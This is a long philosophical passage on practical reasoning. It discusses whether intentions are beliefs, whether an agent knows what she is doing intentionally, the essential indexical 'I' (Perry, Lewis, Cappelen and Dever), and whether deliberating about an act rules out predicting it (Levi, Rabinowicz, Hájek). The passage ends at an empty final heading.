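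Michael Thompson imagines people who explain actions only by other actions, as in "I'm chopping the nuts because I'm making a salad". Someone who is still slicing persimmons would have to say both that he is chopping the nuts, since that is part of making the salad, and that he isn't, since he hasn't started. To avoid this confusion, these people might begin to say "I'm going to chop them", "I intend to" or "I want to", depending on how far the work had got. Thompson thinks that we also use "intend" and "want" to show how far along an action is, rather than to name a state of mind. If he is right, both sides of the dispute about whether an intention is a belief wrongly assume that an intention is a mental state.

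The Stanford entry on intention raises a difficulty for Thompson. Suppose someone means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. He can no longer take the shortest route, so it is unclear whether he is still on the way to doing so. If he isn't, Thompson's theory implies that he no longer intends to, and then it is hard to say why the turn was wrong. It seems easier to say that he has an intention and that his walk has departed from it. People also intend things that don't correspond to any one action in progress, such as having either wine or dessert but not both.

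Sebastian Rödl keeps intention and action together in a different way. He holds that when things go well, the intention with which someone acts *is* her knowledge of what she is doing. When they go badly, she merely intends, which is a defective case of the same thing. Some philosophers likewise treat knowledge as basic and mere belief as falling short of it. Ana can't know that she is boarding unless she is already boarding, so this knowledge can't cause her to board. Rödl therefore can't distinguish it from other knowledge by its effects and has to rely on something like Anscombe's formal cause.

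Fix calls the general view *practical cognitivism*, a name he takes from Stephen Engstrom, and finds it in Aristotle, Kant, Anscombe and Christine Korsgaard. It says that practical reason is a way of knowing that differs in kind from theoretical reason. The name is easily confused with cognitivism about practical reason, which says that practical norms are ultimately norms for belief. Fix argues against those he calls intellectualists, including Raz, Derek Parfit and R. Jay Wallace, who think that practical reason is theoretical reason about reasons for action. They think a person makes up her mind twice, first about what she ought to do and then about what she will do, and that the second step belongs to the will.

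Fix argues that this view undermines itself:

1. If practical reason only describes reasons that exist independently of it, its judgments have nothing to do with action.
2. A person then can't act *from* her judgment about her reasons, because acting is the work of a separate capacity.
3. But nothing is a reason for her to act unless she can act from her representation of it.
4. So there are no reasons for action, and practical reason as intellectualists conceive it has no subject matter.

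The second step looks the most doubtful. Seeing and reaching are different capacities, but a person can reach for a cup because she sees where it is. An intellectualist can say that judgment guides the will in much the same way, and Fix needs a demanding sense of "from" to rule this out. Intellectualists can also easily explain how Ana can judge that she ought to get up and still stay in bed. It is less clear how she can do this if practical reason is the human will, as Fix thinks.

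Even if the argument works, it doesn't count against David Velleman's view. According to Fix, a representation is practical if it produces its object and represents that object as depending on it. Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations do both. A theory on which intentions are beliefs can therefore meet Fix's test, and showing that it leaves something out requires returning to the example of the shopper.

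### A false belief and the blame for it

A cognitivist about intention can describe the shopper without mentioning a second kind of mistake. The shopper believed he would buy butter and didn't, so his belief was false, and he is to blame because it was up to him whether it came true. The detective's belief was also false, but it would have been wrong for him to make it true by swapping the margarine for butter. So perhaps each mistake was just a false belief, and the two men differ in what they should have done about it.

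This can't be quite right, because people often make their own beliefs false without making any mistake. Ana might predict that she'll be hungry by eleven and then eat such a large breakfast that she isn't. She made her belief false, but she didn't do anything wrong by eating. The cognitivist has to add that the shopper was *supposed* to make his belief true. Velleman adds this by distinguishing between creating a truth, which he calls directive cognition, and reflecting one.

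But Velleman has trouble explaining why the shopper should make the belief true. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum object that a person can satisfy the aim of knowing himself just as well by giving up a belief about himself as by living up to it. If the shopper notices his hand closing on the margarine, he could keep his self-knowledge accurate by thinking "So I'm buying margarine". That would be correcting the list, which Anscombe thought absurd. Velleman can reply that buying margarine makes less sense to the man, given that he wanted butter for a cake. This reply may be enough in most cases, but it means that the man should put the margarine back because of his reason for wanting butter, not because of any demand to have true beliefs.

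A shopper who doubts himself is a harder case for the cognitivist. Suppose that, like the cyclist, he expects to forget, so he doesn't believe he'll come home with butter. He then walks past it. He had no false belief about what he would buy, but he still made the same mistake in action as a confident shopper who forgets.

None of this proves that an intention can't be a belief. A railway timetable is both the company's plan and a forecast for its passengers. If the 9:10 leaves at 9:25, the company has failed to carry out its plan, and the forecast was wrong. An intention could also be subject to both standards. But Anscombe's argument shows that the standard for plans is not just the standard for forecasts applied to a special subject, and Velleman seems to concede this with his notion of directive cognition.

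### Acting without knowledge

Anscombe also claims that a person who does something intentionally *knows* that she is doing it. The shopping list example does not establish this stronger claim. Donald Davidson challenges it with the example of a man who presses hard as he writes and intentionally makes ten carbon copies without believing that he is succeeding.

One argument for the claim is that the question "Why?" doesn't apply to someone who says "I didn't realise I was doing that". Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum point out that people say this when they were completely unaware of what they were doing, so the argument shows only that agents must have some awareness of what they are doing. Another argument starts from processes. If a house is burning and later has burnt down, that is no accident. Likewise, if Ana is writing a letter and later there is a finished letter, that is no accident,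 even if she stopped to cook. Her scattered bits of writing are connected because she represents herself as writing a letter, so her representation is true, and not by accident, which brings it close to knowledge.

Defenders of Anscombe use the same idea against Davidson. Thompson's reply works for a copier who can check the sheets and try again. If he has only one attempt, say in a copying competition, these defenders deny that he makes ten copies *intentionally*, because success would be too much of an accident. This reply is consistent, but it seems to imply that a basketball player who sinks a difficult shot at the buzzer doesn't do so intentionally either, although he was trying to and did it through skill. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum mention survey results that appear to support Davidson's verdict on the copier.

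Schwenkler describes a case in which the defenders can't appeal to accident. A man is pumping water into one of several cisterns to poison a household. He knows that some of the cisterns are broken but not which ones. His happens to be sound, so he is filling it, and he is fully in control of what he does. The question "Why?" applies, and he can answer it. But he can say only that he *thinks* he is filling the cistern. His belief could easily have been false, since he might have been standing at the next pump, and most philosophers hold that such a belief isn't knowledge.

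Piñeros Glasscock has argued for the same conclusion using a case of gradual change. Suppose the man at the pump tires so slowly that he can't tell one stroke from the next, until his strokes no longer move any water. At some point near the end, he will still be pumping water but will no longer be confident that he is, or will be confident when he could easily have been mistaken. Defenders could say that practical knowledge, unlike other knowledge, doesn't have to be safe from error, but then it is unclear why they should call it knowledge.

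Rödl's distinction between good and defective cases doesn't help here, because the man at the sound cistern succeeds. Saying that practical knowledge is independent of what happens doesn't help either. Many readers have found this idea in section 45 of *Intention*, where Anscombe asks how there could be knowledge of something that isn't the case. She answers by repeating that the mistake is in the performance. Ozaltun thinks they misread the passage, and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. That seems the better interpretation, since a director whose builders have all gone home doesn't know that they are putting up a wall.

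Some of Anscombe's sympathisers, Schwenkler among them, therefore say only that people *normally* know what they are doing intentionally. But if practical knowledge makes an action the action it is, every intentional action must involve it. They might do better to say that the agent's understanding of what he is doing plays this role, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. The man at the sound cistern understands his pumping as a way of filling the cistern, and filling it as a way of poisoning the household. This understanding gives his action its order and determines what would count as a mistake in carrying it out, even though he can't be sure that the water is going where he wants it to.

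## Whether a practical conclusion must be first-personal

The man at the pump has to understand that *he* is filling the cistern. If he knew only that somebody in a grey coat was filling it, and had forgotten that he was wearing one, he would know something true about his own action without knowing what he was doing. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that thoughts people express with "I" play a role in action that no other thoughts can. If they are right, the first-person form may be what Ana's conclusion adds to her friend's, "Ana will take the 9:10", which is about the same person and the same train.

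### The shopper and the two gods

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what he came to believe at that moment. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and this was true of him. "I am making a mess" is a better answer, because it explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well.

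"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, or on when or where. Perry calls it essential here because the explanation fails if any name or description replaces it. Pointing doesn't help either. If Perry had mistaken his reflection in a mirror for another shopper, he could have pointed at it and truly said "He is making a mess", then pushed his cart faster. "Now" works similarly. A professor who wants to be on time believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, yet at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

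Suppose Ana is drinking coffee at the station and hasn't looked at the seat number on her ticket. She hears that the passenger in seat 12 must board at once to catch the 9:10. She believes it, and she doesn't like to see anyone miss a train, but she doesn't move. The means-end fact she has learned is about her, but she can't use it to decide what to do until she realises that she is the passenger in seat 12.

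Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that no number of additional facts about that passenger would guarantee that Ana found out. He imagines a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out that he lives on the tallest mountain, he would learn something new, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

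Someone might object that there is a further fact, because there could be a second world just like this one except that the gods have traded places. Perhaps the god on the tallest mountain doesn't know which of these worlds he is in. Lewis replies that telling him wouldn't help, because his world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could live on either.

### Three accounts of what "I" contributes

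Lewis had previously taken a belief to be a relation to a proposition, which he understood as a set of possible worlds. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to place oneself in one of the worlds where it does. The gods have narrowed the possibilities down to a single world, so they can't be missing a proposition. Lewis therefore proposes that believing is always ascribing a property to oneself. The god who finds out where he lives ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Similarly, someone with the belief about glue ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where the glue dissolves. Lewis calls attitudes of this kind *de se*, Latin for "about oneself", and he thinks that desires work the same way. Someone who wants to visit Swindon wants to have the property of visiting Swindon.

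He also applies the idea to deliberation. In an example he adapts from Perry, Rudolf Lingens is lost in a library and has lost his memory. He has read that there are two such amnesiacs, one in the Stanford library, where the way out is downstairs, and one in the Widener library, where it is upstairs. He has worked out that he is one of them, but not which. There are four possible worlds to consider:

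| What the two amnesiacs do | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | He gets out | He stays lost |
| Both go up | He stays lost | He gets out |
| The Stanford one goes down, the other up | He gets out | He gets out |
| The Stanford one goes up, the other down | He stays lost | He stays lost |

Lingens can't decide what to do just by asking which of these worlds he would like to live in. In the world where both amnesiacs go down, one gets out and the other doesn't, and Lingens wants to be the one who gets out. Lewis says that decision theory can allow for this with very little change, by attaching probabilities and values to the situations a person might be in instead of to whole worlds. If Lingens is 70 per cent confident that he is at Stanford, he has a 70 per cent chance of getting out by going down and a 30 per cent chance by going up.

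Perry's solution keeps propositions but separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, and most of them will look in their carts. But each of them believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. Perry's fellow shoppers can also believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that goes with "I". One belief can therefore lead to different behaviour when a person holds it in different ways. The professor believes all day that his meeting starts at noon, but he thinks of it first as something that *will start*, then as something that *is starting*, and then as something that *has started*, and he ought to prepare, then go, then apologise.

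Lewis and Perry disagree about when two people believe the same thing. In another of Perry's examples, a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Lewis says that Heimson believes what Hume believed, since both ascribed to themselves the property of being Hume, though only Hume was right. Perry says that they were in the same state but believed different things. For Perry, then, Ana and her friend can believe the same thing about who will be on the train, though Ana believes it in a way that her friend can't. For Lewis, Ana ascribes to herself the property of being about to take the 9:10, while her friend ascribes to herself a different property, something like having a friend who is about to take it. Lewis concedes that Perry's account works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. Either account explains why Ana stays in her seat, so the choice between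 them doesn't matter much here.

Both are accounts of *belief*, however, and apply to the professor's opinion about the time as much as to anyone's plans. Perry and Lewis both drew on Héctor-Neri Castañeda's work on "I" and "he himself". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, recalls that Castañeda already called "I" and "now" essential indexicals because of the limits on defining them in other terms. Castañeda went further with intentions, arguing in *Thinking and Doing* (1975) that what someone intends is what he called a practition, not a proposition. "I will take the 9:10", meant as a forecast, expresses a proposition, which is true or false. The corresponding intention has a content we might write as "I to take the 9:10". It mentions the same person and act but joins them differently, and it isn't true or false. Orders and requests also have practitions as their contents,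 such as "Ana to take the 9:10", so a practition needn't be first-personal unless it is the content of an intention.

This account puts the difference between deciding and forecasting into the content, though it is hard to say how much this explains. If Aune is right that ordinary logic is enough for intentions, there is little need for a separate logic of practitions. One could also draw the same distinction with a single proposition and two attitudes towards it, as Broome did when he let "I'm going to register" be the content of a belief or of an intention. Castañeda's notation marks the difference between "I'll take it" as a plan and as a forecast, but we still have to explain that difference by how people use the two thoughts.

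### Acting on third-person information

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that there is anything here to explain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* quotes them, "there are no interesting or distinctive explanatory connections between indexicality and agency". Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. Most philosophers would explain this by saying that he believes "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever think that the following can be a complete explanation:

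- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- François wants François not to be shot.
- François believes that if François ducks under the table, he won't be shot.
- So François ducks under the table.

This account must explain why some people who have these beliefs and this desire don't duck. Anaïs, standing nearby, might have them too but run for help. Cappelen and Dever answer with what they call the Action Inventory Model, on which an agent forms intentions about what various people are to do and also has an inventory of actions she can perform. When she notices that an intention matches something in the inventory, she acts; otherwise the intention leads to no action. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anaïs's, so they act differently because their abilities differ, even though they have the same thoughts. Ofra Magidor, who published a similar attack in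 2015, says that Jack lifts Jack's legs to run while Jill lifts Jill's, a difference that can lie in how their bodies are wired.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, say that many readers took the model for a theory of how people really act. They meant it only to show that action *could* work this way, which is enough to refute the claim that first-personal thoughts are necessary. They go on to describe other agents that could manage without such thoughts. Jeeve Stobs is a chief executive too distracted to keep track of where he is. When he wants a beer, his assistants find one and bring it, and if he forgets how to call them, they read his wishes from a brain monitor. A company can launch a product because it wants customers and believes that the product will attract them, without any of its files or employees representing the company to itself as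 "I". (They also include a robot that marks its own position on a map like that of any other object.)

They use all these cases to warn against what they call the overrepresentation fallacy. A fielder who catches a fly ball has to run so that a certain mathematical quantity stays constant, but he needn't have any beliefs about that quantity. His eyes and legs just have to respond to it. Similarly, Ana has to be in the right position relative to the carriage door to board, but it doesn't follow that she has to represent herself as being in that position.

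The warning is sound, but some of the examples are better than others. When Stobs's assistants detect a wish for beer on their monitor and bring him one, it isn't obvious that Stobs has done anything. When parents notice that a baby is thirsty and bring it water, they are the ones acting. The company is a better example, since companies do plan and take steps towards their goals. Someone could object that a company acts only through employees who think "I'd better order the glass", but this seems to concede that the company's own reasons needn't contain an "I".

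The inventory model has more trouble with Ana at the station. She wants the passenger in seat 12 to board, and she is able to board, but she doesn't. Cappelen and Dever can say that her inventory lists the action as "Ana boards" and that she hasn't noticed the match, because she doesn't know that Ana is the passenger in seat 12. This would be an ordinary case of knowing one thing under two names, like believing that the morning star is a planet while doubting that the evening star is one, a puzzle that goes back to Gottlob Frege. But suppose that Ana, like Lingens, has lost her memory, and then reads the name "Ana" beside seat 12 on the passenger list. If her inventory contains "Ana boards", she should now board the train with no idea that she is Ana, and people don't behave like that.

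In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber (2019) argue against what they say is an increasingly common view, that Perry's cases are just instances of Frege's puzzle. One of their reasons is that objective information is enough to resolve Frege's puzzle but not Perry's cases. An astronomer can tell someone that the morning star is the evening star, but nobody can help Lewis's gods in that way because they already know everything an astronomer could tell them.

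Ruth Millikan's earlier criticism of Perry (1990) suggests how the model could cope with the amnesiac. She thinks that each person has an "active self-name" in thought, which names someone whose behaviour the thinker knows how to affect directly. People express it with the word "I", but it isn't an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context of use. Ana's inventory could then list the action under this name, and the amnesiac would stay put because she hasn't connected her active self-name with "Ana". This seems right about what she has lost. But an active self-name does what Perry wanted from "I", since no public name or description of Ana can replace it and it is what leads her to act. The remaining disagreement is whether this way of thinking about oneself is strictly an *indexical*, which matters to philosophers of language but hardly affects what practical reasoning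 is.

"Now" is harder to replace in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Morgan rejects a well-known argument that action requires "I" but thinks that a parallel argument about "now" succeeds. Ana can use the same name for herself all her life, but a name for the present moment would be out of date as soon as she used it. If she plans to board at 9:05, she needs some way to register that 9:05 has come. Cappelen and Dever could say that a mechanism like an alarm clock might make her act without any thought about the time. That may be possible, but someone who decides for herself when to act seems to need such a thought.

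### Defending the first person

José Luis Bermúdez has given the most explicit argument that impersonal explanations of action are incomplete. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book, set it out in three premises:

1. A set of attitudes can't correctly reconstruct an agent's practical reasoning if it is possible for someone to have all of them and not act.
2. An agent who has all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation still won't act if she believes that she isn't the person it refers to.
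3. For any impersonal explanation, an agent could have all the attitudes in it and believe that she isn't that person.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the premise about reference doesn't apply to some actions. Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger and believes that she'll be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. These thoughts don't refer to Herman, so he can't be confused about whether he is the person they refer to. They also object that the first premise is too strong. Alex's thirst and her belief that there is water in the glass explain why she picks it up, even though she wouldn't have picked it up if someone had tied her to the chair. We explain actions on the assumption that conditions are normal, and being wrong about who one is may not be normal.

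They add a parody in which Alex wouldn't pick up the glass if she believed that everyone on earth would be tortured as a result. By Bermúdez's reasoning, a complete explanation of why she drinks would have to mention a belief about torture. The parody shows that we can't prove a belief necessary for an action just by finding an opposite belief that would prevent it. But the two cases differ when the person has never thought about the matter. Most people who pick up a glass have never asked whether it would lead to torture, and they still drink. Ana has never asked whether she is the passenger in seat 12, and this is enough to keep her in her chair. So recognising herself seems to contribute to her getting up, and isn't just the absence of an unusual obstacle. The argument supports Perry's claim about human beings who think of themselves by description, but it doesn't prove that every possible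 agent needs an "I".

Dilip Ninan objects to the inventory model on other grounds. Only François could ever perform the action "François ducks", but in another sense he and Anaïs can do the same thing, which is to duck. *Ducking* is in both of their inventories, so the model can't explain why only François ducks. Stephan Torre adds that having an ability isn't enough. Suppose Anaïs had the magical power to make François duck but didn't know it. She presumably wouldn't use it, so an agent has to know that an action is one of her own options. Cappelen and Dever argue that even if first-personal thoughts explain why these two people act differently, it doesn't follow that such thoughts lie behind *every possible* action.

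Matthew Babb argued in 2016 that the first person enters practical reasoning through the intention. On this view, practical reasoning is about what one will do oneself, and only one's own action fulfils the intention it leads to. Gjelsvik takes the same line of defence, starting from an account of intentional agency. Suppose Ana intends to take her mother's suitcase to the platform, and a porter takes it before she can pick it up. She has what she wanted, but she hasn't done what she intended. The same distinction applies to Herman, whose belief and desire are about Nora and the door. If he intended only *that the door be closed*, his wife could fulfil his intention by closing it, but she couldn't if he intended to close it himself. Cappelen and Dever leave this intention out when they explain his action by his belief and desire. Babb's point seems correct, but it doesn't follow that Herman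 has to think of himself as "I" to have such an intention.

### Intending to do something

English suggests that what a person intends may simply be an act, rather than a proposition about himself. In "Herman intends to close the door", the phrase "to close the door" has no subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Babb's defenders have to rule out this alternative, since "Intend: to duck" contains no first person, whereas "Intend that: I duck" does. Similarly, a recipe that reads "whisk the eggs" doesn't mention who is to whisk them, but whoever is following it knows to do it themselves.

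This view allows François and Anaïs to have the same intention if both mean to duck, and it explains why only the person who has an intention can fulfil it, because nothing in the content could refer to anyone else. It has more difficulty with intentions about other people, such as a mother's intention that her son be in bed by eight. Its defenders can say that she intends *to see to it* that he is in bed, which is probably true, since she wouldn't intend it if she thought she could do nothing about it. They must also explain how intentions combine with beliefs, as when Ana intends to be in Leeds and believes that she'll be there only if she takes the 9:10.

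Lewis's theory supplies such an account. An infinitive like "to take the 9:10" stands for a property, and Lewis holds that properties are the objects of both belief and desire. Intending to take the train and believing that one will take it can then share an object, namely the property of taking it. An infinitival content is already *de se* on this theory, although nothing in it corresponds to the word "I". The attitude is first-personal because the person relates the property to herself. This seems to describe Ana better than either alternative in the encyclopedia. She needn't think about herself in addition to the train and the platform, but the boarding she is settled on must be her own.

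Lewis's own examples also count against using the infinitive to prove that intentions aren't beliefs. In one, he expects to shovel snow, and he counts expecting as a kind of believing. "Ana expects to trip on the platform" has the same grammar as "Ana intends to take the 9:10", so an attitude isn't practical just because its content is infinitival.

### First-personal forecasts

A student who hasn't studied and thinks "I will fail the exam" has a first-personal thought by any of these standards. In Lewis's terms, she ascribes failing to herself. In Perry's terms, she believes it by being in the state that goes with "I", and nobody else can believe it of her in that way. The "I" is also essential, because if she had seen a list of predicted marks and believed only that candidate 31 would fail, she wouldn't have been upset until she found out that she was candidate 31. Yet she is forecasting,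 not settling what to do, and she may hope that she is wrong. She could use the same words if she had decided to fail on purpose, and Marušić and Schwenkler find nothing distinctive in a practical conclusion taken by itself. Even someone who denies that intentions are beliefs can agree that the "I" in her thought doesn't distinguish a decision from a forecast.

Purely theoretical questions can be first-personal too. Lewis describes an insomniac who wonders what time it is. He may know that he lies awake for the whole night of 13 February and still not know that it is now 3:49. He has nothing to decide, but he can't state what he wants to know without referring to his own position in time. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a common way of drawing the contrast, on which theoretical reasoning addresses questions in impersonal terms accessible to anyone, while practical reasoning starts from the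 agent's own predicament. The insomniac's question doesn't fit this contrast, and neither does a hiker's question about which lake she is looking at.

A first-personal belief can lead to action only in someone with the right aims. Perry says that responsible professors who think "The meeting is starting now" will set off if they are just down the hall and curse if they are across the campus, while those on leave will smile. They all have the same kind of thought about the present moment, but it gives those on leave no reason to act. Once Ana realises that she is the passenger in seat 12, she can apply what she knows about the train to her own case, but she could still decide to finish her coffee and miss the train.

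Whether practical reasoning requires first-personal content depends on what "first-personal content" means. If it means only that Ana's intention concerns her own action, and that nobody else can carry it out for her, the requirement is plausible and close to what "settling what to do" means. If it means that she must represent herself with a special concept, Cappelen and Dever give good reasons to doubt it, at least for agents unlike us. Neither reading would separate her decision from a forecast, because her friend on the same platform can think "I'm going to miss my train" without having decided to miss it.

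## Whether one can predict an act while deciding on it

Ana's friend on the platform can forecast that he'll miss his train because he has nothing left to decide, whereas Ana is still deciding whether to board hers. If practical reasoning is a way of predicting one's own conduct, as Ratoff thinks, then working out what she'll probably do should help her decide, or even be the same thing as deciding. But some philosophers and decision theorists think she can't sensibly forecast her choice while she is making it.

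Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart gave an early version of this view in their 1958 paper "Decision, Intention and Certainty". They held that a person can become certain of what she'll do in two ways, by inferring it from evidence or by deciding. If Ana is uncertain because she hasn't made up her mind, she needs to think about whether to go, and more evidence about her habits won't help. They added that someone who claims to know from his record what he will do implies that the act won't be fully voluntary. A gambler who says "I know I'll end up in the casino tonight" sounds as if he is talking about something that will happen to him. But this argument is about certainty, and Ana might think only that she'll probably board.

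Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't assign a probability of zero or one to any of her options. On the strong thesis, she assigns them no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, and Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi applies the thesis only to the choice a person is making now. Hieronymi mentions the familiar example of Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. If he is deciding today whether to promise the review, Levi would let him use this prediction as he would use one about a colleague. The thesis applies once he sits down and asks whether to start writing.

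### Bets on one's own acts

Decision theorists often measure a person's confidence by the bets she would accept. If Ana would pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.7. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for a person's own acts. Suppose staying in bed is worth £4 more to Ana than taking the train, and someone offers her a bet that she'll take the train. The table compares three such bets with bets on rain at the same prices. The figures for the first two bets come from Rabinowicz.

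| Price | Payout | Net gain if she wins | Price ÷ payout | Bet on rain, at probability 0.7 | Bet on taking the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £15 | £5 | 0.67 | Accept: expected gain of 50p | Accept: the train is now worth £1 more than bed |
| £4 | £6 | £2 | 0.67 | Accept: expected gain of 20p | Refuse: bed is still worth £2 more |
| £90 | £100 | £10 | 0.90 | Refuse: expected loss of £20 | Accept: the train is now worth £6 more than bed |

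Ana's choices about bets on rain reveal how likely she thinks rain is, because the odds determine whether she should accept them. But a bet on whether she takes the train changes what taking it is worth to her. She accepts the bet if the gain is big enough to get her out of bed, whatever the odds, so her choices don't reveal how likely she thought she was to take the train before anyone offered her a bet.

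Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes Ana is certain she'll board if boarding becomes the better option. If she might stay in bed anyway, paying £90 would be rash. But if she is certain that she'll do whatever is best, and can work out what that is, she is certain of her choice, which even the weak thesis rules out. He then repairs the argument by requiring only that Ana think it likely that she'd accept a generous bet and then board. The offer then raises her probability of boarding, so it can't measure what that probability was before.

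Rabinowicz accepts this much, but he concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates, rather than that Ana has no probability for her act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek compares her case to falling asleep. He is highly confident that he'll fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he'd still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would destroy his confidence, but he was confident before anyone offered it.

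Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal Ana's probability without changing it. She is offered a bet at a fixed price, and if she agrees, the other party decides whether she buys or sells it. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that she'll board, and the bet pays £100 if she does. At a price of £60, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At £50, buying has an expected gain of £10 and selling an expected loss of £10. If she has no idea whether she'll be buying or selling and judges the deal by its worst case, she'll agree only at £60. Since she doesn't know whether boarding would win her money or lose it, the deal gives her no new motive either way. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this ignorant, but the example shows that a probability for one's own act could affect some possible choice.

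Levi argues that such a probability would restrict Ana's options. Suppose she prefers the train, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she takes the train. She could buy the ticket for £99 and board, which would leave her £1 better off than just boarding. Even at £100 she'd lose nothing. Her betting rate for the train is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she'll take it. But Levi holds that an act isn't an option for someone who is certain that she won't do it, so staying in bed isn't an option for Ana. By the same reasoning, nobody ever has an irrational option, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out. Levi thinks we should avoid this result by not assigning Ana probabilities for the acts she is choosing between.

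Rabinowicz replies that Ana is willing to buy the ticket *and board*, but this doesn't imply that she is willing to buy the ticket. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that Ana is choosing among combinations of acts, and must assume she would carry out any combination she chose. If she is only choosing whether to buy the ticket, she isn't deliberating about the train, and Levi allows her to assign a probability to taking it.

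This is a fair answer to Rabinowicz, but the argument still assumes that probabilities are betting rates, and Levi says that his conclusion is conditional on this. Hájek finds another gap in the argument, since a rational person needn't be certain that she'll choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not have worked out yet which option is best, and until she has, she can't rule any of them out. Levi claims only that Ana's probabilities for her options are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", not that it is incoherent for her to have them. This more modest claim survives the objections to the betting arguments.

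### What a forecast could contribute

Spohn also thought that such probabilities are useless, because a person chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Rabinowicz suggests two uses for them. Ana can save time by not considering options that she is very unlikely to choose, such as walking to Leeds. The other use comes up in the puzzle Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death, who predicts well, will come for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he'll be in. As he starts to favour fleeing to Aleppo, it becomes more likely that Death is waiting in Aleppo. He then starts to favour staying in Damascus, which makes it more likely that Death is waiting there. His probabilities for his own acts matter here only as evidence of where Death is, and they don't give him a reason to do whatever he is likely to do.

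In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that people need beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate. But *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) reports that he also considers reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" always fallacious. On his account, Ana's confidence that she'll decide to take the train rises and falls with how good the train looks to her, and she has decided when that confidence reaches certainty. Because these beliefs are self-fulfilling, she has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom, and she may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. If Joyce is right, Velleman can accept that prediction and decision go together, but Ratoff faces a problem, because he counts evidence about what she does for its own sake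 as a reason for action.

Hájek is more willing to accept that people can predict an act while deciding on it. He imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when the dean of one raises her salary offer by $10,000. Even if she hasn't finished deliberating, it is natural for her to become more confident that she'll go there. He also imagines that you know a great deal about somebody's decision and have formed a view of what she'll probably do, and then discover that she is you. It would be odd if your view suddenly vanished, since you usually know more about your own leanings than any onlooker does.

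Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in a person's credences are ordinary. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is now 75 per cent confident, and nobody finds this mysterious. But a slow calculation could produce a gap like hers, and Liu and Price think that deliberation excludes prediction for a deeper reason. They appeal to transparency, Richard Moran's idea that a person answers the question of what she'll do by considering what to do. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he *expects* to order it. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. His phone might predict his order from his past breakfasts, but the guest, unlike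 the phone, takes responsibility for the order.

They conclude that much of the dispute is verbal. Joyce calls a half-formed intention a belief, while Frank Ramsey would say that the belief comes only after the intention. This seems right about Joyce and Levi, who agree that the probability of an act is no reason to do it. It is less convincing about people who are tempted. A man trying to give up smoking can think "I'll probably give in" while he is still deciding whether to light a cigarette, even without a prediction from his phone. If he then treats that thought as settling the matter, he has stopped deciding. So a person can predict an act while deciding on it, but the prediction can't replace the decision. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using such predictions in deliberation, but argues that what a fully rational and strong-willed person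 would do still has some weight for the rest of us.

Ana does need to know what would happen *if* she took the train. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory seems to require her to predict her act for this, because the theory uses the probability of a result given the act. That probability is usually calculated by dividing the probability of the act and the result together by the probability of the act. Levi counts this against Jeffrey's theory. Rabinowicz and Hájek point out that one can treat the conditional probability as basic instead of calculating it. Ramsey had already said in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without having a degree of belief in *p*.

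Ramsey also said that "If I do *p*, *q* will result" can be read as "Either I won't do *p*, or *q* will result". He warned that this differs from an ordinary "either … or", because the agent decides whether she'll do *p* rather than trying to discover it.

### A program that proves what it will do

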